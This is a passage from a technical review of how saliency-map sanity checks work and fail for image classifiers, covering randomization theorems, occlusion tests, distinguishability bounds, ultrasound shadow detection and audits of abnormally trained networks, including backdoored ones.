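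The plain gradient did equally well on the tasks with several objects. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and reported no similarity scores, but their examples are enough to refute the idea that guided backpropagation always ignores training. The examples are also consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that the method depends on the convolutional filters, which a network has to adapt when it learns a new task. They do not show that guided backpropagation would reveal damage to the dense layers of VGG-16, where Nie and colleagues found hardly any effect.

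Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with maps that are independent of it. They dispute only that the 2018 experiments show that guided backpropagation produces such maps. They also conclude that if both methods pass a well-designed check, the check is too weak to help anyone choose between them.

The results of sanity checks also depend on the kind of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the checks on text classifiers in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* and found that the conclusions about images do not directly carry over to text.

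### Why noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a tester who looks for low SSIM rewards noise. Take matching windows $u$ and $v$ from the maps before and after randomization, fix their mean brightness, and assume that their covariance is not negative. The theorem states that the expected absolute SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and that this minimum is at most

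$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+c_2}$$

The bound follows from the formula for SSIM, which is a product of two factors. The first contains only the means and cannot exceed 1. The covariance appears only in the numerator of the second, $(2\sigma_{uv}+c_2)/(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+c_2)$, so setting it to zero gives the bound. Suppose both windows have variance 0.05, $c_2$ is 0.0009, and the means are equal. If a method's map keeps some of its structure and the covariance is 0.03, SSIM is 0.0609/0.1009, or about 0.60. If the maps are independent noise, SSIM is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.01.

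Binder and colleagues proved similar results for the rank correlation and for the squared difference between normalized maps, so switching to another of these measures does not help. These results matter for gradient maps because the gradient of a deep ReLU network varies so erratically that it resembles noise. When the maps change after randomization, the tester cannot tell how much of the change comes from the new weights and how much from the method's noise.

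Noise can make two maps less alike but not more alike. The theorem therefore casts doubt on passing results and on rankings by similarity score, but it does not explain why guided backpropagation failed on Inception v3.

Small changes to a method can also turn a failure into a pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) adds a competition between classes to gradient times input and LRP. Each modified method uses the gradients for all classes and sets pixels to zero where the chosen class loses the competition. Both methods then pass, but the paper says only that the change "possibly" improves the maps. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both checks and still be useless for the task at hand.

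As with integrated gradients, the result of the check can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a full weight randomization test on 28 images for RISE, among other methods. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting class scores. The maps before and after randomization had a rank correlation of −0.076, and their top tenths of positions overlapped by 0.096, close to the roughly 0.10 expected by chance. Yet their cosine similarity was 0.999, which on its own would look like total failure. RISE maps are smooth, and two nearly flat maps have a cosine similarity close to 1 wherever their small peaks lie.

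### What survives in a partly random network

Noise explains undeserved passes. Binder and colleagues also explain why a good method can look as if it had failed. For most of the cascade, the lower layers still have their trained weights. The network then has the form

$$f(x)=g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ stands for the intact lower layers and $g$ for the randomized upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever $g$ is. A correct map must therefore be dark there both before and after randomization, and shared dark areas make the maps similar.

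To illustrate this, they kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12, randomized the remaining layers with five random draws, and computed LRP maps. The outlines of a fish, a face with a hat, and a golf ball with its flagstick stood out both before and after randomization, while a lake surface and grass stayed dark. Maps that explained only the output of layer 12 already had much the same pattern.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives $n_L$ large inputs and $n_S$ small ones, and each large input is at least $K$ times any small one. If the large inputs together contribute a positive amount, the probability that the small ones contribute more is at most

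$$P=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}\right)$$

This rewrites the bound that Binder and colleagues derive from the Cauchy distribution. For $K=5$, the probability is about 6 percent with equal numbers of large and small inputs, and about 17 percent with nine small inputs for every large one. New weights therefore change the neuron's output, but the places with strong activations probably still dominate it. The theorem covers only a single neuron. For whole networks, Binder and colleagues offer examples and activation statistics from three trained models.

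Skip connections preserve even more. They carry a layer's input past its weights and add it to the layer's output, so randomizing the weights affects only one of two terms:

$$\hat f(x;\theta)=A(x;\theta)+B(x)$$

The random weights $\theta$ do not appear in $B$. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and compared the scores for all 1,000 classes before and after. The scores remained strongly correlated for some layers. When they split an LRP map into the part that passed through the weights and the part that passed through the skip connection, only the weighted part changed much. A saliency map should hardly change when randomizing a layer hardly changes the function.

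These arguments do not excuse every failure. The argument about skip connections applies mainly when the tester randomizes a single layer inside the network. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tracked the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 during the cascade. Once they had randomized the first layer, accuracy fell to about 0.1 percent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Maps meant to explain a class should change at that point, at least in the parts that show evidence for or against it. Lower layers that keep their trained weights also cannot explain the failure of guided backpropagation on bone X-rays in the work of Adebayo and colleagues, because it failed even with a completely random network.

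### Does success on occlusion tests clear a failing method?

Binder and colleagues began their study because occlusion tests and the weight randomization check gave contradictory rankings of saliency methods. An occlusion test covers the regions that a map ranks highest and records how much the class score falls. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly. Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), and replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, although those three methods look better in the weight randomization check.

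An occlusion test examines the trained network that people use, which is an advantage over the randomization check, since that check examines networks nobody would deploy. But the occlusion test replaces ordinary images with damaged ones, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the kind of damage.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had measured how large this dependence can be. They used a convolutional network that classified small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 86 percent accuracy, four saliency methods and an edge detector. Their main measure was the average drop in the class score over $L$ steps, where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ pixels have been replaced:

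$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

They averaged this value over all 10,000 test images. When they removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input did best if they filled the gaps with the average color, and SHAP did best if they used random colors. When they removed the least important pixels first, where a smaller drop is better, the edge detector and Deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input did worst. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform color, and painting over those areas removes little that the network uses.

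Rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the rankings agreed. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and one dataset, so they warn that their results show only that such tests can be unreliable.

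The edge detector's success does not directly explain Binder and colleagues' result, because they removed the most important regions first, and the edge detector did poorly in that order. The results for Deep Taylor decomposition are more troubling. It uses the $z^+$-rule and is one of the methods that Sixt and colleagues found insensitive to the class. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, they could not distinguish it from the gradient if they filled in average colors, and it did worse than the gradient if they filled in random ones. The advantage of failing methods on occlusion tests therefore seems to depend on the network, the size of the regions or the fill-in.

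A good occlusion score and a failed randomization check may have the same cause. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extended the image-copying result of Nie and colleagues from guided backpropagation to a class of methods that includes LRP with the $z^+$-rule. These methods all discard part of the backward signal in a way that aligns the resulting map with the input image. Zheng and colleagues interpret such maps as a picture of the input information that reached the decision, rather than as a score for each pixel. Covering that information damages the prediction, so the map gets a good occlusion score. Random weights do not disturb the alignment, so the map looks much the same for a random network and fails the randomization check.

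Passing an occlusion test is evidence that a saliency map marks regions the network needs, but it does not show that the map depends on the particular weights or class that someone debugging the model wants to examine.

Simple controls help put such scores in perspective. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) compared 12 methods that perturb the input against two controls, a random map and a map that is brightest in the center. On tumor images cut from lymph-node slides, they measured how well each map separated tumor pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The center map scored 0.681, ahead of RISE at 0.620, LIME at 0.599 and plain occlusion at 0.568. Without the center map for comparison, RISE's score might have looked like a modest success.

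### Two repaired versions of the check

Hedström and colleagues tried to fix the weight randomization check itself. Their smooth variant deals with noise by applying SmoothGrad's averaging to every method's maps before comparing them:

$$q_{\text{smooth}}=\rho\big(E_{\text{SG}}(x),\;\hat E_{\text{SG}}(x)\big)$$

$E$ stands for maps from the trained network and $\hat E$ for maps from the randomized one. The subscript marks the average, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure, here SSIM. The results stabilized at around 50 noisy copies. As Binder and colleagues' theorem predicts, averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse, while guided backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule barely changed.

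Averaging reduced the largest difference in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise it removes therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap. Averaging also requires many more maps and partly turns every method into SmoothGrad, so the maps being tested are no longer the ones a user would see.

The efficient variant does not compare two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins, computes the entropy $H=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$ from the share $p_b$ of pixels in each bin, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

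$$q_{\text{efficient}}=\frac{H(\hat E)-H(E)}{H(E)}$$

Suppose there are four bins instead of 100, and the trained network's map has 70 percent of its pixels in one bin and 10 percent in each of the others. Its entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map spreads the pixels evenly, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.47. A noise map has the same entropy before and after the network is randomized, so it should score about zero, which is what a tester wants.

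In experiments with ten methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST, no method was consistently best, and guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. The random map ranked lower than in the original check, but in some settings it still scored slightly better than LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. The efficient variant also does not detect changes in location, because a histogram ignores where the pixels are. If the bright area of a map moves from a dog to the sky and the distribution of pixel scores stays the same, the variant gives a score of zero, even though the explanation has changed.

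Hedström and colleagues also scored each version of the check from 0 to 1 on how reliably it behaves under small and large disturbances. The original check scored between 0.52 and 0.69, the smooth variant between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient variant between 0.55 and 0.74. Each variant beat the original in 12 of 16 settings, but the gains were modest and often smaller than the variation between runs.

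The order of randomization made a more visible difference. When Hedström and colleagues started with the layer nearest the pixels, SSIM fell faster for all methods, and even the maps from guided backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule changed noticeably. They conclude that every method they tested passes a yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the weights. This is true but generous, because destroying the lowest filters disturbs everything computed from them. Randomizing in this order is therefore a weak test of whether a map depends on the upper layers, which distinguish between classes.

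Neither variant has replaced the original test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists the work of Hedström and colleagues under the original. Zimmermann and Loho still randomized from the top in 2026, but used the result only as a complementary diagnostic, citing the objections of Binder and colleagues. *Playing the Network Backward* also kept the cascade but dropped SSIM because of the same objections.

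### How to run a check that can be trusted

A careful tester starts by choosing images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, so that there is a reason for a trained network's map to differ from a random network's. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs are easy to imitate. Because the tester knows which object matters, the pairs also show whether the original map was right, not just whether it changed.

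The tester then records each image's class scores and the overall accuracy to confirm that randomization changed the model's outputs. If the new scores still correlate with the old ones, as in the ResNet-34 with one random layer, similar maps are not evidence against the method. In *Playing the Network Backward*, by contrast, the output of a fully random ResNet-50 no longer depended on which segments LIME hid, so LIME produced constant maps. Their similarity to the originals counted as 0 by convention, so LIME appeared to pass perfectly even though there was nothing left for it to explain.

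When comparing maps, the tester keeps the signs wherever they carry meaning and separately reports the result without them. Binder and colleagues divide each map by the square root of its average squared score. They advise against scaling by the largest value because a single extreme pixel can then distort the comparison. It also helps to use at least one measure of rank and one of visual structure, because RISE and LIME each pass on one and fail on the other.

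Three controls make the numbers interpretable:

| Control | How to use it |
|---|---|
| Fresh noise map for each network | Gives the similarity of unrelated maps. A method that scores this low may be sensitive to the weights or merely noisy. |
| Maps from the trained network for slightly noisy copies of the image | If these differ as much as the maps after randomization, the change is no evidence of sensitivity to the weights. |
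| Edge detector | If the method's maps resemble the edge map before and after randomization, they probably follow the image. |

The tester should treat the outcome as a pass or a fail for the given network, images and measure. Binder and colleagues accept this use of the check. They object only to ranking passing methods by how far their similarity falls, because a noisier method would rank higher.

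## Which jobs a failed check rules out and which it leaves open

Suppose a method clearly fails a carefully run check. Whether it is then useless for debugging depends on an argument that Adebayo and colleagues only sketch. In full, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The job requires someone to tell state A from state B, such as a healthy network from a damaged one.
2. The method gives the same map in both states.
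3. Therefore, nobody can do the job by reading the map.

### Identical maps

The argument is valid, and the proof is short. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat every use of a saliency map as a hypothesis test. A rule $h$ takes the map and returns the probability of announcing state B. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it announces B when B is true, and its specificity is the probability that it does not announce B when A is true. The average of the two is the balanced accuracy, which is ½ for blind guessing. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the maps in the two states, then

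$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\big[h(E_B)+1-h(E_A)\big]$$

If $E_A=E_B$, the two $h$ terms cancel, leaving ½. This holds whether the rule is a radiologist's judgment or another neural network. More images don't help if the maps are identical for every image.

The conclusion holds only for the two states in the premises, so a method that cannot distinguish A from B may still distinguish A from C. Maps counted as "the same" may also differ in overall size, because Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 before comparing them. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues allows such a difference for LRP with the $z^+$-rule, because the starting relevance can still scale the whole map. A person looking at the scaled map cannot see this difference, but a program that reads the raw scores might detect it.

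### Nearly identical maps

In practice, maps usually change a little. The maps a user sees also vary within each state, because images differ and so do healthy networks trained from different random starting weights. Each state therefore has a probability distribution over maps, $P_A$ or $P_B$. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$d=\tfrac12\sum_m|P_A(m)-P_B(m)|$$

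It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no map in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_A$ and $P_B$ give to any one set of maps. This leads directly to a limit on accuracy. If a rule announces B for all maps in a set $R$, its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P_B(R)-P_A(R)\big)\;\le\;\frac{1+d}{2}$$

A rule reaches the limit if $R$ contains exactly the maps that are more likely under B. The same result follows from a theorem in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024), and *Optimal Sketching for Trace Estimation* (2021) has a short proof that no algorithm can do better.

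For example, suppose a user sorts maps by whether they are bright mainly on the object, on both object and background, or mainly on the background. In state A the shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent, and in state B they are 50, 35 and 15 percent. The distance is $d=\tfrac12(0.10+0.05+0.05)=0.1$, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 55 percent. The user reaches it by guessing B unless the map is bright mainly on the object. This rule is right for 50 percent of maps in state B and 60 percent in state A.

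The checks do not measure $d$, and a similarity score can be a poor substitute. If a fault adds 0.01 to one corner pixel of every map, and that pixel is otherwise always zero, SSIM stays close to 1, but a program that reads the pixel detects the fault every time, so $d=1$. Noise maps, by contrast, have an SSIM near 0, but their distribution is the same in both states, so $d=0$. High similarity after randomization is therefore a bad sign for someone who compares maps by eye, but a program may still detect the difference.

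### Adding up weak evidence

An accuracy of 55 percent per map can still be useful if the user has many maps. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements of any saliency method. Suppose a program reduces each map to one number, such as the share of the total brightness that lies in a corner of the image. In both states the number follows a normal distribution with the same spread, but in state B its mean is higher by 0.25 standard deviations. The best cut-off lies halfway between the two means. When the program averages over $n$ independent images, the difference between the means stays the same, while the standard deviation of the average shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The accuracy is therefore

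$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.25\sqrt n}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. One image gives 55 percent, and 50 images give about 81 percent.

Treating the maps as independent is a strong assumption, because they all come from one network. If that network's maps happen to be brighter in the corner for harmless reasons, averaging over more images will not remove the effect. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the variance comes from shared effects like this.

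| Images | Accuracy if all variation is independent | Accuracy if a tenth of the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 50 | 81% | 64% |
| 200 | 96% | 65% |

With shared variation, the accuracy levels off at about 65 percent however many images the program uses.

People can pool weak judgments too. Kontorovich and Avital study how to combine yes-or-no answers from independent experts. With 50 experts who are each right 55 percent of the time, the paper's general bound guarantees that the best combination is right at least 61 percent of the time, and a direct calculation gives about 76 percent. The 76 percent is lower than the 81 percent from averaging because a yes-or-no answer leaves out how strong the evidence was.

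Pooling cannot help if the distributions are identical, because there is no shift to detect. But a tester who reports only the average similarity between pairs of maps could miss a small shift that goes in the same direction on every image.

### The check and the job compare different models

The weight randomization check compares a method's saliency maps for a trained network with its maps for a random one. Someone looking for a spurious feature needs to distinguish two trained, accurate networks, one that learned from clean data and one that learned from contaminated data. Even a complete failure of the check does not establish that the method's maps would be the same for these two networks.

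For the birds that always appear against blue sky, correct maps for a healthy network and a random one may both be bright on the bird, as with the MNIST digits, and the method then fails the check. But if a network has learned to rely on the sky, its map could still be bright there, which would make the fault easy to see.

On the pairs of pictures made by Yona and Greenfeld, guided backpropagation did not reveal the difference between the pretrained network and a random one, but it did reveal the difference between the pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. This is a counterexample to a plausible assumption that Adebayo and colleagues seem to make, that a map which survives the destruction of all learned weights will also survive any smaller change. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes more generally that a failed weight check shows that the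 architecture alone can produce maps that look like explanations for a particular method and task, not that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

The table sorts some common jobs by the states a person must tell apart to do them. A failed check applies only to the network, images and measure it used.

| Job | States to tell apart | What a failed check settles |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a network runs without its trained weights | Trained network, random network | Rules the method out, since the check uses this pair |
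| Noticing that one layer was reset | Trained network, same network with that layer random | Rules the method out if the tester randomized that layer alone |
| Noticing that all labels were scrambled | Networks trained on true and on shuffled labels | Rules the method out if it failed the label check |
| Finding a spurious feature | Networks trained on clean and on contaminated data | Leaves the question open |
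| Noticing unfamiliar inputs | Two inputs to the same network | Leaves the question open, since both checks keep the input fixed |

The last row shows how far the 2018 conclusion about outliers goes beyond the evidence. An edge detector uses no model, but its output depends on the image, so a program could use it to flag a blank or badly blurred photograph.

A proof that applies to trained weights would rule out the jobs that a failed check leaves open. Sixt and colleagues come close to one for LRP with the $z^+$-rule, because their theorem requires matrices without negative entries but not random weights. If two trained networks are deep enough, meet the theorem's conditions and differ only in their upper layers, the rule must give nearly the same map for both, apart from its scale. Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation copies the image does not carry over to trained networks,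 because it assumes that the weights of different layers are independent, and training makes them depend on each other.

Without a proof, an experiment with planted faults is needed to test whether saliency maps reveal a fault. The experimenter trains several healthy networks and several faulty ones, since healthy networks also differ from one another, and computes maps for the same images on each. A person or program learns to tell the two groups apart using maps from some of the networks, then classifies the rest. If balanced accuracy stays near 50 percent over many images, that is good evidence that the maps do not reveal this fault, at least to that kind of reader. If accuracy is clearly higher, the method is somewhat useful for detecting the fault, even though it failed the sanity check. Researchers have run such tests with several kinds of planted faults, with mixed results.

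### Why passing is not enough

A saliency method needs to pass a sanity check only if the job requires telling apart the same two states as the check. Passing is never sufficient, partly because of noise but also for other reasons.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that maps from a large group of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail to show what the user wants to know. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

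The one-variable models $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=\min(2x,1)$ both rise from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But near the input, $f$ rises with $x$ and $g$ is flat, so you cannot tell from the score whether a small change in the feature would affect the output. You can tell from the plain gradient, which is 1 for $f$ and 0 for $g$ at the input.

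By the general theorem, for any two ways a model could respond to a feature near the input, there are two models that respond in those ways but have the same score for the feature. No rule based on that score can therefore beat guessing for all models. The theorem assumes that the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as moderate-size ReLU networks do, and that the baseline lies outside the neighborhood of the input being considered. It concerns the worst case, so a method could still do well on the networks that training usually produces.

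Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used 20 test examples per network. They tested whether saliency methods could show if the output was sensitive to a given feature, and whether raising or lowering that feature would increase the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all cases. On the five tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, every method was close to chance, including the gradient, which passes the randomization checks. However, the features in the image experiments were single pixels, and looking for a bright region over a hospital tag is an easier task.

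Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly, then testing the model directly by changing the feature and recording the output. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time without false alarms. This calculation assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input.

### Jobs that do not depend on the model

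Invariance doesn't rule out a saliency method for a job that doesn't require telling two models apart. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare some saliency methods to unsupervised image processing, such as edge detection, segmentation and noise removal. An edge detector only has to find edges, so ignoring a classifier's weights is no reason to reject it.

A saliency method that fails a sanity check can still be usable for rough localization. *SonoNet* (2016) locates parts of a fetus in ultrasound images by taking the absolute values of a saliency map, blurring them and computing a box from the result. It also keeps only the scores whose sign fits the structure it is looking for, because bones appear bright and usually get positive scores, while heart vessels appear dark and usually get negative ones. A box is right if it contains the structure, whatever the classifier relied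 on, so a map that ignores the classifier's weights could be good enough if only one object is in view. With several objects, the map has to separate them, but guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a cat and a dog in the same image.

A saliency map that doesn't depend on the weights is useful for studying the architecture itself, because researchers can compare architectures without the result varying with each random draw of weights. Adebayo and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks that started from random weights removed noise from a single image or filled in missing parts without any other training data. The architecture alone evidently favors certain kinds of images. Nie and colleagues made a similar comparison between convolutional and dense networks with random weights.

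### Finding shadows in ultrasound images

In ultrasound images, bone and other dense tissue block the sound and leave dark shadows behind them. *Automatic Shadow Detection in 2D Ultrasound Images* (Meng, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2018) used guided backpropagation to find these shadows. Adebayo and colleagues cite this work next to their example of CT scans with random diagnoses, but the system is meant to mark shadows, not to explain a classifier.

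It works in four steps:

1. A network learns to tell images with shadows from images without them, using about 7,300 fetal scans with one label each. Guided backpropagation then produces a map, which marks mostly the edges of the largest shadow.
2. The system paints over the pixels with the highest and lowest 2 percent of scores. A second network tries to turn the result into a shadow-free image, and the places it changes are added to the map.
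3. A separate procedure selects all pixels that are about as dark as a typical shadow. Ten images with hand-drawn shadows supply the typical brightness.
4. The final confidence map gives high values to dark pixels that lie close to the areas from step 2.

Meng and colleagues compared the maps with hand-drawn shadows using the Dice score, $2|M\cap H|/(|M|+|H|)$, where $M$ is the area the system marks and $H$ is the hand-drawn area. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap.

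| Map | 48 images of other body parts | 643 brain images |
|---|---|---|
| Older method based on random walks | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Guided backpropagation (step 1) | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| With the second network's changes (step 2) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Final confidence map (step 4) | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The guided backpropagation map beat the older method but overlapped only modestly with the shadows. On the images of other body parts, most of the final score came from adding pixel brightness. Meng and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they used for scoring, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high. They also gave the final map to a program that outlines the fetal head and abdomen to measure them. In individual cases where the program had failed before, the overlap between its outline and the correct one improved by up to 10 percent.

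A failed randomization check does not count against this use, but it raises the question of whether the classifier is needed. If guided backpropagation only traces edges, an edge detector could replace it in step 1, and no classifier would need training. Meng and colleagues did not test this. A fair comparison would run the edge detector's output through the same later steps, choose its thresholds with the same care, and score both versions on images not used to choose the thresholds. It would measure how well the first and final maps overlap with the hand-drawn shadows, and how accurate the head and abdomen measurements are. Testing a version that uses only brightness, with no map, would show how much step 1 contributes.

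If the edge detector did equally well, the system would still work but wouldn't need the classifier. If it did worse, perhaps because it also traces the skull and other anatomy, guided backpropagation would probably be adding something the classifier had learned. Running guided backpropagation on the same network with random weights would show whether it was.

Newer methods have since replaced saliency maps in this job. The same group soon replaced the loosely connected steps with networks trained on a few rough hand-drawn examples to mark shadows directly. *Weakly Supervised Estimation of Shadow Confidence Maps in Fetal Ultrasound Imaging* (Meng, Sinclair and colleagues, 2018) reports that the new system is much more accurate. *Shadow Reduction in Ultrasound Imaging Using Differentiable Simulation and Radiance Field Decomposition* (2026) presents a method that needs no shadow classifier.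 It simulates how sound travels through tissue, estimates the tissue's properties from the image, and uses them to redraw the image with weaker shadows.

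## Finding damaged or abnormally trained models

The debugging task most similar to the sanity checks is detecting that a network has lost some of its trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) tested this with the cascading weight check on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, using SSIM and rank correlation to compare the maps. The maps from guided backpropagation, Deconvnet, Deep Taylor decomposition and an LRP variant called LRP-SPAF barely changed when the upper layers were reset. The same was true of PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate how much of an input is signal rather than noise and send only the signal back. All six methods change the backward pass in ways that lose most of the information from the upper layers, so someone who relied on their maps would miss the damage.

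That matters little in practice, because even a method that passes the check is a poor tool for this fault. A user can tell that a map has changed only by comparing it with one saved from the intact network, and anyone who can save a map can also save a checksum, a short code computed from all the weights that changes if any weight does. An accuracy test can also detect the fault. Adebayo and colleagues note in their appendix that resetting weights visibly changes accuracy, and a few dozen labeled photographs are enough to reveal that a network has dropped to chance level on 1,000 classes. An accuracy test could miss a single reset layer in a network with skip connections, like the ResNet-34 whose class scores hardly changed in Binder and colleagues' experiment, but a checksum would detect it.

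### Comparing a suspect network with healthy ones

Saliency maps would be more valuable for faults that leave ordinary accuracy intact. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether maps reveal such faults. They trained 12 reference models, all ResNet-50 networks that learned ImageNet with the same settings but different random seeds. They then collected 24 ResNet-50s with seven kinds of abnormal training:

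- Randomized smoothing (3 models) adds random noise to the training images.
- Adversarial training (6 models) uses images with small changes chosen to cause errors.
- Shape bias (1 model) comes from training on pictures repainted in other styles, so that texture is no longer a reliable cue.
- A backdoor (6 models) is a planted rule: if a certain trigger appears in an image, the network gives a class chosen by the attacker.
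- The spurious feature (4 models) is the number of the correct class, printed in the corner of 10, 30, 50 or 100 percent of the training images.
- A missing class (3 models) means that the training data contained no pictures of, for example, backpacks.
- Blurred faces (1 model) hide information that the network needs for a few classes, such as harmonicas.

Denain and Steinhardt call the first three kinds stark, because they usually lower accuracy on ordinary test images, and the other four subtle.

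They compared four saliency methods and a visualization method called Caricatures, which synthesizes an image to show what a layer responds to in a photograph. To score a suspect model on one image, they measured how far its map $z$ is from the reference models' maps $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and divided by how far the reference maps are from each other:

$$A=\frac{D_{\text{suspect}}}{D_{\text{reference}}},\qquad D_{\text{suspect}}=\frac{d(z,z_1)+\dots+d(z,z_n)}{n}$$

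$D_{\text{reference}}$ is the average distance over all pairs of reference maps. The distance $d$ is LPIPS, which compares another trained network's internal responses to the two maps. LPIPS agrees well with people's judgments of how similar two images look.

Suppose there are three reference models, and the pairwise distances between their maps for one image are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.22, which average 0.22. If the suspect's map is 0.30, 0.26 and 0.28 away from theirs, its average distance is 0.28 and its anomaly score is 0.28/0.22, or about 1.27. The reference models score 1.00, 0.95 and 1.05 when each is compared with the other two. A second suspect with distances of 0.21, 0.24 and 0.23 would score 1.03, which is within the reference models' range.

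Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 ordinary ImageNet images, which helps reveal small shifts that recur across images. They counted a model as detected if its average was higher than that of every reference model. The table gives the number of models detected with each method.

| Fault | Models | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
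|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Shape bias | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious feature | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Detecting the severe faults is only weak evidence that saliency maps are useful, because an accuracy test reveals most of these faults. Some of the faulty models also differed from the reference models in other training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, which could have raised their scores.

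The subtle faults are more informative because Denain and Steinhardt kept the training settings identical for them. Guided backpropagation exposed 67 percent of the backdoored models, compared with 50 percent for Grad-CAM and 17 percent for integrated gradients. For spurious features, integrated gradients exposed all the models, guided backpropagation half and Grad-CAM a quarter. Of all 24 models, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients each exposed 15, and Grad-CAM exposed 13.

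### How much the percentages can bear

Each backdoored model accounts for 17 percentage points, so it is worth asking what chance alone would produce. If a method's maps contained no trace of the backdoors, the 12 healthy and 6 backdoored models would be roughly interchangeable. The highest of the 18 scores would then belong to a backdoored model with a probability of 6/18, or one in three. The single detection by integrated gradients therefore means nothing. Four detections require the four highest scores to belong to backdoored models, and the probability of that is

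$$\frac{6}{18}\cdot\frac{5}{17}\cdot\frac{4}{16}\cdot\frac{3}{15}\approx 0.005$$

So the guided backpropagation maps very probably contained a trace of the backdoors. The same calculation gives about 0.025 for Grad-CAM's three detections, so these six models are too few to rank the two methods.

The ranking also depends on the distance measure. LPIPS can use different networks, and the main results use AlexNet. When Denain and Steinhardt switched to VGG, guided backpropagation exposed only one of the six backdoored models and integrated gradients exposed two. With SqueezeNet, guided backpropagation exposed five and integrated gradients exposed one. With either network, guided backpropagation also exposed one of the three missing-class models. Denain and Steinhardt describe their results as robust to the choice of distance, which is true of the broad pattern and of integrated gradients' success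 with spurious features, but not of guided backpropagation's lead on backdoors.

The reference models also made the task easier than it would be in practice. They differed only in their random seeds, while real networks differ in architecture and training settings as well, and more variation among healthy models would make faults harder to detect. Half of the backdoored models had the trigger in 30 to 50 percent of their training images, far more than a careful attacker would risk.

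### Finding the images that cause trouble

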